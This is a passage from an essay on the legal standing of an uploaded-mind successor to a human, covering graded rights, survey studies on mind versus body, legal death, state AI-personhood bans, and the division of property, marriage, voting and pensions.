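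Graded rights would avoid the sudden drop. The successor with 71% would get 71% of the house and owe 71% of the mortgage, leaving it with 170,400, and the heirs would get the other 69,600. But this would reward people for losing memories, even if the division of money looks fair. Each lost percentage point would be worth 2,400 to the heirs, who might recommend the cheaper scan. Somebody who owed 500,000 and owned nothing could have a technician leave out 29% of his memories, and his successor would owe only 355,000. The creditors would have to claim the other 145,000 from an empty estate.

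Many rights can't be held in part. A person is either married or not, for example. A society could count 0.71 of a vote, but it would then have to explain why a voter with dementia still has a whole one. Grading standing would be worst, because a successor with a tenth of Mara's memories might feel pain as sharply as she did, so it needs full protection from torture.

It seems better to drop the single score. Standing should depend on what the successor is like now, and an official can then check separately whether it meets the requirements of each of Mara's rights. Courts already do something similar with living people, who may be capable of marrying but not of managing a business. Woike and colleagues also suggest that different practical purposes may call for different criteria of identity. Degrees are still useful for deciding how much help a successor needs, because a guardian's powers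 can grow or shrink as the successor's condition changes.

This approach also has drawbacks. It requires several hearings, whereas a threshold requires one, and each right needs its own minimum, which will sometimes be arbitrary. It can also produce awkward combinations, such as a successor who owns the house where Mara's spouse and child live but has no family tie to either of them.

Some losses may also be temporary. The missing 13 years could still be in the original scan, and better software might recover them, so an official should order the company to keep the scan and should put off any final division of the property while a repair looks likely. The successor may not want the repair, because after five years of living as someone who never had a child, it might fear that 13 years of Mara's memories would turn it into a different person. It should be free to refuse, as a patient may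 refuse an operation, but the heirs shouldn't then have to keep waiting.

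## Which rights pass, and by what legal route

If an official checks each of Mara's rights separately, the successor may keep her house but not her marriage. Ordinary people don't seem to think that everything a person has must pass to the same recipient, so this split need not mean that the official has failed to decide whether the successor is Mara.

### Whether obligations follow the mind or the body

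In Study 1 of *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (Protzko, Tobia and colleagues, 2023), 289 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk read about J, who borrows $10,000 and gets a speeding ticket on the way home from the bank. J then suffers a head injury, and surgeons replace the damaged part of the brain with stock tissue. Some participants read that J could no longer swim, others that J had lost all moral conscience. Participants thought J had changed far more in the second case, but this made no difference to what they thought J owed. Across both cases, 87% said J still had to repay the loan and 92% said J still had to pay the ticket. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, though this didn't significantly affect the results.

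J's case has only one candidate for the original person, so the later studies added a second. In Study 2a, surgeons swap the brains of two women, Jane and Anne, after Jane has taken on a $2,000 obligation. Participants chose which woman's bank account the money should come from. Of the 257 who thought somebody still had to pay, 50% took the full amount from the account that Protzko and colleagues assigned to Jane's body, and 21% took it all from the other. The 50% may overstate how many thought the debt stayed with Jane's body, because someone who thought that both the debt and the bank account went with her mind would have picked the same account.

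Study 2b surveyed 1,500 adults chosen to resemble the US population. In its scenario, John has just received a $2,000 fine and a 20-month prison sentence for cheating on his taxes when surgeons swap his brain with Adam's. The figures below cover the 77% who understood that John's memories went with his brain, and only the first question each of them saw.

| Question | Wholly the mind | Wholly the body | Any other answer |
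|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the fine? | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| Who goes to prison? | 41% | 11% | 48% |
| Who drives the car? | 25% | 13% | 62% |
| Who sleeps with the spouse? | 26% | 21% | 53% |

The last column includes people who divided the matter between the two men. No answer received a majority on any question. For prison, almost four times as many people chose only the mind as chose only the body, but for the spouse the two groups were nearly the same size.

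In Study 3, with another 1,500 adults, people were more likely to favour the body if they believed in hidden physical essences, for instance that a heart transplant from a violent criminal could make the recipient a little more violent. Study 4 compared 679 laypeople with 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers. The professionals were more likely to assign both the fine and a work contract to the body, and 40% of them said that John was wherever his body was, against 32% of laypeople.

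Protzko and colleagues suggest that professionals may prefer the body because it is easy to identify and to enforce a debt against. If so, Mara's bank might accept a successor it could identify just as reliably, for example through an official register. A register won't help if bankers have some deeper attachment to bodies.

Every candidate in these studies had a living human body, so the studies can't show what people would think of a machine. In Version A, nobody has Mara's body any more. Someone who thinks debts follow the body might accept the successor as the next best thing, or might say the debt now belongs to her estate. Version C is easier because the woman at home has both Mara's body and Mara's mind. The results therefore support letting her keep her place more than they support giving it to the machine in Version A.

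### Legal death and coming back from it

Most American states count a person as dead once breathing and circulation, or all the functions of the brain, have stopped irreversibly. A destructive scan irreversibly stops both. A believer in conversion could object that the brain's functions have started again in a computer, but a doctor who saw the sliced brain would probably still certify the death.

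If a person is converted gradually, there might never be a death to certify. Muzyka argues that if an artificial arm controlled by the brain counts as part of the body, an artificial brain should count as still containing a human being. He adds that anyone who can afford an upload can also afford lawyers to prove it. The comparison with an arm works best while the rest of the body is alive, because the arm then belongs to a living person.

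Once the death certificate exists, Mara's marriage is over, her heirs can claim the estate and her pension stops. A successor that wants its former legal position back has to undo these changes. The closest parallel in existing law is the treatment of missing people who return.

Under *Chapter 2121* of the Ohio Revised Code, a court can declare a missing person dead after five years without news, or sooner if the person faced a specific danger. If the person turns up within three years of that ruling, the court can cancel it. The heirs must then return the property, or its value if they have sold it, minus what they spent maintaining it and supporting the person's dependants. Anyone who bought property from the heirs keeps it, and the person's marriage stays dissolved.

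Suppose Mara's heirs sold her house, paid off the mortgage and had 240,000 left. If they had spent 5,000 on repairs before the sale and 35,000 on supporting her child, they would owe her 200,000 on her return.

Donald Miller left his home in Ohio in 1986 after losing his job, and a court declared him dead in 1994. According to CNN (2013), he came back around 2005 without knowing about the ruling. In 2013 he asked the court to reverse it, about 16 years after the deadline for doing so. The judge observed that Miller seemed to be in good health but told him, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Walking dead invade Ohio* (2013), "you're still deceased as far as the law is concerned."

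Miller wanted a driving licence and his Social Security number. According to the ABA Journal's *Man who appeared in court is legally dead, judge says*, his former wife opposed him because she couldn't afford to repay the death benefits she had received for their children. Lowering the Bar's *“No, You’re Still Deceased,” Judge Tells Dead Man* notes that the Ohio law treats such a death as real "for all purposes" under state law, and raises the question of whether Miller could take a job there or would have to pay tax.

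In Version B, if the abductor leaves no trace, Mara is a missing person, and a court may declare her dead after five years. If the police found her successor on a server four years after that, a rule like Ohio's would prevent the court from reversing the declaration, even if the judge were certain that the machine was Mara.

The deadline makes sense for a house that has a new owner or benefits that a family has already spent, but it makes very little sense for the ability to get an identity card. A better rule for successors would restore legal existence whenever the proof arrives, but after the deadline it would let other people keep what they had received in good faith.

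Advocates of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, have proposed preparing the paperwork in advance. *Michael Anissimov reports from Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* (Anissimov, 2008) describes a meeting in Florida where Lori Rhodes suggested two kinds of death certificate, one for an irreversible end of life and one for a reversible one. A person who was revived would then receive a certificate of revival. The person's Social Security number would get the suffix B during suspension and R on revival, so that nobody else could receive the number in the meantime.

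This would spare a successor from overturning a declaration of death. But somebody would have to decide who qualifies for the reversible certificate, and Mara's spouse might wait decades without knowing whether they were free to remarry. A revival certificate also assumes that the person who wakes is the one who was frozen. That assumption is fairly safe if doctors revive the same brain, but it is disputed for a scan.

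### Four legal routes

Under continued legal personality, the law treats the successor as Mara, so all her rights carry over without passing from one person to another. It is the only one of the four routes that can preserve her marriage or the years of pension she has already built up. It is also the hardest to justify, because a court must accept, or at least presume, that the successor is Mara. The successor gets only the protections Mara had, which never included a right not to be copied.

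If the court decides that Mara is dead, the fallback is a will or trust, which passes on only what is left after her creditors are paid. A machine without legal standing can't inherit under a will, but a trustee may be able to hold money for its benefit. American states let people leave money in trust for a pet, which can't own property either, and the trustee spends it on the pet's behalf. Many states also allow trusts for other purposes, often for no more than 21 years. A trustee could pay for Mara's electricity in the same way, if the trust's terms and state law allowed it.

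At the Florida meeting, the lawyer John Didon proposed long-lasting trusts for frozen people. Anyone who challenged the trust would lose their share, and descendants or charities could have limited use of the property in the meantime. The trust would end if revival proved impossible. Mara could instead make a trust for a machine successor end if independent experts concluded that the machine didn't feel anything.

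Under Muzyka's version of a fresh grant, the law treats the successor as Mara's adult descendant from the start, with its own first name and her surname. It is responsible for its own actions, but it doesn't share her copyrights or her seats on company boards. If Mara left no will and a court took the word "descendant" literally, the successor might share her estate with her 12-year-old. A legislature adopting this approach would need to specify whether the successor can inherit without a will.

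Provisional status protects the successor while a guardian manages its affairs. Muzyka considers making an emulated person an "adolescent" for three to five years, with the original countersigning most of its decisions. He admits that a five-year-old's emulation would then become an adult when the child was only ten. He also considers keeping the emulation subordinate until the original dies, but expects bloodshed, since the emulation would gain its freedom and everything else by killing the original.

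The original person is a poor choice of guardian for the successor, because both may want the same house. An independent guardian could pay the running costs, keep the estate intact and bring the successor's claim to court. Guardianship needs an end date, and the successor should be able to ask a judge to end it early. Most successors would later move to one of the other legal routes.

A machine that only acts for a living person doesn't need any rights to pass to it. In *The Use of “Uploaded Mind” Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent*, a master's thesis on Finnish law, Kauppi (2021) asks whether somebody could use a computer copy of their mind to make legal commitments while they were away. Unlike a will or a power of attorney, which has fixed contents, the copy might give a different answer each time. Kauppi still concludes that it could declare its owner's intent wherever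 the law doesn't require a physical document, a physical signature or witnesses, and that its use of artificial intelligence makes no legal difference.

So a living Mara in Finland could perhaps let her copy order a sofa, but not make her will, which normally needs two witnesses there. She would own the sofa and owe the money for it. The thesis treats the copy as a tool, so its conclusion can't support a claim that the copy owns anything. The conclusion could even count against a successor, since the same machine might have spent years signing things as someone else's tool before it claimed to be a person.

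### Laws that deny personhood to machines

Some legislatures have tried to block these routes in advance. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. The law's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee followed. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar bills in 12 states. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

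Whether these laws would apply to Mara's successor depends on their wording. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), artificial intelligence and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The section doesn't define artificial intelligence, and a scan of Mara's brain isn't an obvious example, since nobody designed the way she thinks. The ban on granting personhood also might not apply to a successor that claims to be Mara, because it would be asking to keep the personhood she has had for 45 years. A judge could still decide that a computer is an inanimate object and has no personhood to keep.

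Utah closed the second gap. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars courts and other governmental bodies from granting personhood to artificial intelligence or an inanimate object, or recognizing it in them. The act, which AGORA reproduces as *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. The successor could argue that Mara belonged to the species and that it is Mara, but a court would more likely see a computer, which doesn't belong to any species.

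Tennessee's law, which dates from April 2026, is the clearest of those three. According to FastDemocracy's page on *HB 849* (2025), a "person" in the state's code doesn't include a software program, computer hardware "or any type of machine". This covers the successor regardless of how it was made. In the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors cite AI chief executives, AI election candidates and harm from chatbots; they weren't thinking of converted people. Judges sometimes consider a law's purpose when its wording is unclear, but the wording of this law is clear.

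The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which hadn't become law by September 2026, would go further. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" and produce outputs by computation. A faithful emulation of Mara would fit this definition. The state would declare it nonsentient, and any marriage it entered would be void. It could neither own property nor be liable for anything, so her bank couldn't collect any debt from it. All assets "associated with" the system would belong to whoever developed, deployed or operated it. In Version B that could be the abductor, who would then have a claim to whatever the successor earned, a result the drafters presumably didn't intend.

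These laws fit gradual replacement worst. In month 60, devices do 60% of the work of Mara's brain, and the rest of her body is unchanged. An artificial hip doesn't make someone a machine, and none of the four texts sets a percentage of replacement at which a person becomes one. As long as Mara's body is alive, a court would probably treat the devices as implants.

AI Frontiers argues that such broad bans are premature, and that legislatures could address particular dangers with narrower bans, such as one on voting by AI. A state that wanted to keep its ban could add an exception for a machine proven to derive causally from one person's brain. The exception should require the original scan records, because otherwise companies would claim that their chatbots were former people.

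Without an exception, a successor might still act through a company. AI Frontiers notes that the existing bans don't settle whether a non-person can run a corporation, though Ohio's bill would bar a machine from serving as a director or officer. The successor could also argue that a state can't define away the constitutional rights of a citizen who still exists. No court has had to decide this, and a judge who thought Mara was dead would reject the argument.

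### Property, debt and punishment

People own things so that they can plan and rely on having what they need later. Mara's successor in Version A has her plans and may need the money to stay alive, so the purpose of ownership carries over to the successor about as well as that of any other right. Her heirs' claim is weaker than it may seem, because they never had a right to inherit by a particular time.

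A more serious worry is that successors might never die. If Mara's 240,000 grew by 3% a year after inflation and she spent none of it, it would be worth almost 89 million after 200 years. Inheritance normally breaks up fortunes, and many governments tax the estate when the owner dies. This worry justifies taxing old fortunes, perhaps once a generation, whoever owns them, but it doesn't justify taking somebody's house in the first week after her conversion.

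Debts exist so that lenders can rely on promises, and the bank can still rely on Mara's if her successor pays. The successor may object that it never signed anything, but it can't reasonably make that objection if it wants the house. If it accepts only a new grant of rights, the bank should collect from the house and the rest of the estate, as it would after any death.

Prison is a harder case than debt, even though the participants in Study 2b assigned it to the mind more readily than anything else. If the successor isn't the person who committed the crime, imprisoning it would punish someone innocent, which is worse than wrongly making it pay a debt. Criminal courts usually require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and there are reasonable doubts about whether the successor is the same person. But if conversion cancelled a sentence, murderers who could afford it could use it to escape prison.

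Whether a criminal sentence should pass to the successor depends partly on its purpose. To protect the public, a court can restrict a successor that is dangerous now, without deciding whether it is the murderer. Deterrence also works if criminals care about their successors and expect them to be locked up. Only retribution requires the successor to be the guilty person. A fair compromise would be to let the sentence pass with everything else when somebody converts after committing a crime. If the successor gives up the original's place, the court would drop any part of the sentence that serves only retribution. If that seems too lenient, the law could forbid conversion until the sentence is over.

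The length of the sentence would also need a new definition. A machine that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would experience 20 calendar months as more than 1,600 years. If the court counted the machine's own time instead, the machine would be released in under 15 hours. Running it at human speed during the sentence would avoid both results.

### Marriage and the child

Marriage depends on two people's continuing consent, and Mara's spouse consented to live with a human being. The successor may love the spouse exactly as Mara did, but that love doesn't give it a right to the spouse's company.

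The law could presume that the marriage continues unless the spouse seeks a divorce, or that it has ended unless the couple renews it. The second presumption seems better, provided that renewal is cheap and keeps the original wedding date for pensions and similar purposes. Divorce takes time and money, and a grieving husband or wife shouldn't have to go to court to be single. If the spouse has already married someone else, the second marriage should stand, as it would in Ohio after a missing person returned.

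The rule takes away only the legal tie, and only if the spouse doesn't want it back. A spouse who doesn't would end the marriage under the other rule too. Both points weaken the obvious complaint that the rule punishes the successor in Version B, who returns from an abduction to find its marriage legally over.

The official has to be more careful with parental rights than with marriage, because a child can't divorce a parent. The law gives parents their rights mainly for the child's sake. Courts already treat the duty to pay for a child, the power to make decisions and the right to contact separately, and they can do the same here. The duty to pay should pass whenever the property does, because the child needs support whether or not the machine is the same person as the parent. Transferring the power to make decisions is less urgent if the other parent is alive and coping.

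How much contact a successor should have with its child depends on the child. A 12-year-old might be glad to hear a familiar voice at bedtime, or might be trying to grieve while a machine insists that nobody has died. Nobody has studied how children react, because there have been no cases. It would be sensible to begin with short visits with another adult present, ask the child afterwards how they went, and let the successor become a full parent again if the visits go well. This is slow and painful for a successor that remembers the child's birth, but the child is the person least able to leave if the arrangement turns out to be a mistake.

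### Voting, work and pensions

People should have a say in the laws that bind them, and the law would bind Mara's successor. It could be taxed, fined or switched off by court order. If the law treats it as the same legal person as Mara, it keeps her vote. If it is granted a new legal personality, it must meet the age and citizenship requirements itself. The voting age is a rough test of maturity, so a judge could reasonably count the 45 years it remembers. Citizenship is harder, because in the United States it comes mainly from birth in the country or naturalisation, and being started up in an American data centre may not count as birth.

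Apart from copying, the main worry about letting the successor vote is tampering. A secret ballot cannot protect a voter whose thoughts are stored on someone else's disk, so the successor should have an independent host before it votes.

Even honest successors would change the electorate over time. In a town of 100,000 voters, if 1,000 people turned 18 each year and the 1,000 who would have died converted instead, a third of the town's 150,000 voters would be machines after 50 years, and the proportion would keep rising. Young people might find it very hard to change anything. But a 95-year-old woman doesn't lose her vote for having already had so many elections, and a legislature could address the problem later by changing terms of office or how it draws districts.

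A contract for somebody's personal work normally ends when that person dies. But the school hired Mara to teach, and that reason still holds if the successor can teach. The head teacher could treat it like a colleague returning from a long illness, with a trial period and some changes to the classroom. The other teachers may have a stronger objection than the school. A successor that never sleeps and thinks ten times faster could mark essays so quickly that the school might decide it needs fewer teachers. To keep Mara's old post on its old terms, the successor should work ordinary hours at roughly human speed. If it wants to work faster, that is a new job, and other people should be able to apply for it.

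Pensions are the clearest case of a right that can't pass unchanged. A pension fund collects enough for members who live as long as humans usually do, and those who die early pay for those who die late. Suppose Mara's pension is 10,000 a year from the age of 65 and the fund expects to pay it for 20 years. If the fund earns 2% a year after inflation, it needs about 164,000 on the day she retires. It would need 500,000 to pay the same pension forever. The other members, who never agreed to insure anyone against living for centuries, would have to cover the difference.

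Cancelling the pension would also be unfair, since Mara earned it. The successor should instead receive what the fund had expected to pay, either as 10,000 a year for 20 years or as about 3,270 a year for as long as the successor runs. The fund would be no worse off than if she had lived an ordinary life. Biological members who reach 105 don't have their pensions cut, but the fund allowed for them in its calculations.

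State benefits raise a different question because they depend on need. Muzyka wonders whether the law should treat emulated people as disabled, since they can't do anything without an artificial body, or as ordinary people, since that body may be stronger than a human one. A successor that can work and never ages has a weak claim to an old-age benefit, though one with failing hardware has a good claim to something like medical care.

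Mara's family can't keep payments for her death while her successor holds her place. If she had life insurance, the insurer would want its money back, and the Ohio Revised Code may require people who collected on a death that didn't happen to return the proceeds with interest. The family should find this out before the hearing, or they may discover, as Miller's former wife did, that they can't afford the repayments due when a relative is declared alive again.

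### Protections that only a successor needs

Mara never needed a law against being saved and closed. Rothblatt points out that without protective laws, the creator of a conscious program may save and close it, or delete it. A ban on murder might not cover either act, particularly if a backup exists. Protections against these acts belong with legal standing, so every successor that has standing should get them, whichever legal route it uses to claim the house.

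Switching off the successor can mean deletion or a pause, and a pause with no end date can amount to deletion. The successor should have a right not to be deleted and a right to refuse a pause, except in an emergency or under a court order.

The successor should pay for its own power when it can. If it runs out of money, the host should have to store its file safely and tell a public guardian, but shouldn't have to keep it running at a loss for centuries. The guardian could then look for work or cheaper hardware for the successor, and run it more slowly in the meantime.

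Editing a successor needs rules much like those for surgery. A company may want to install a security update that also makes the successor slightly less suspicious of the company. The company should have to get the successor's informed consent before changing anything that could affect memory, character or feeling, and keep the earlier state in case the successor regrets the change. Muzyka describes a status in which an emulation is not a person but the law still forbids harmful alterations, much as it protects livestock. That would be better than nothing in a state that bans AI personhood. The bans in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee don't obviously forbid it, since animals have long had such protection without being persons.

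The rule should forbid anyone from running a second copy of the successor without its consent, or from storing a copy it doesn't know about. This also protects other people, who would otherwise have to deal with another claimant. A complete ban on copying would endanger the successor, because it may need backups or have to move to another computer.

### The routes in Mara's case

The table assumes the successor can feel, no statute excludes it, and only Version D lost anything in the scan. "Contested" marks an entry that a reasonable person could reject because of their view of identity or because someone else has a strong competing interest.

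| | A: chosen, body gone | B: forced, body gone | C: copied, body lives | D: only partly kept, body gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House and mortgage | Continued personality, with a will in reserve (contested) | Provisional status, then continued personality (contested) | Mara keeps both; fresh grant for the successor (contested) | Continued personality, with a guardian if it can't manage money (contested) |
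| Marriage | Continues if the spouse renews it (contested) | Continues if the spouse renews it (contested) | Mara stays married; the successor is free to marry | Continues if the spouse renews it (contested) |
| Child | Duty to pay passes; contact grows if it suits the child (contested) | Duty to pay passes; contact grows if it suits the child (contested) | Mara stays the parent; the successor may ask for contact (contested) | Duty to pay passes with the property; supervised contact first (contested) |
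| Vote | Continued personality (contested) | Continued personality, once it has an independent host (contested) | Mara keeps hers; fresh grant after a waiting period (contested) | Continued personality (contested) |
| Teaching post | Passes if it can still teach (contested) | Passes if it can still teach (contested) | Mara keeps it; the successor may apply for other jobs | Passes only if it kept her knowledge and can be trusted with pupils (contested) |
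| Pension | Passes at its human-lifespan value (contested) | Passes at its human-lifespan value (contested) | Mara keeps hers; the successor starts its own | Passes at its human-lifespan value (contested) |
| Protection from deletion, editing and copying | From the first day | From the first day, with a guardian | From the first day | From the first day, with a guardian if needed |
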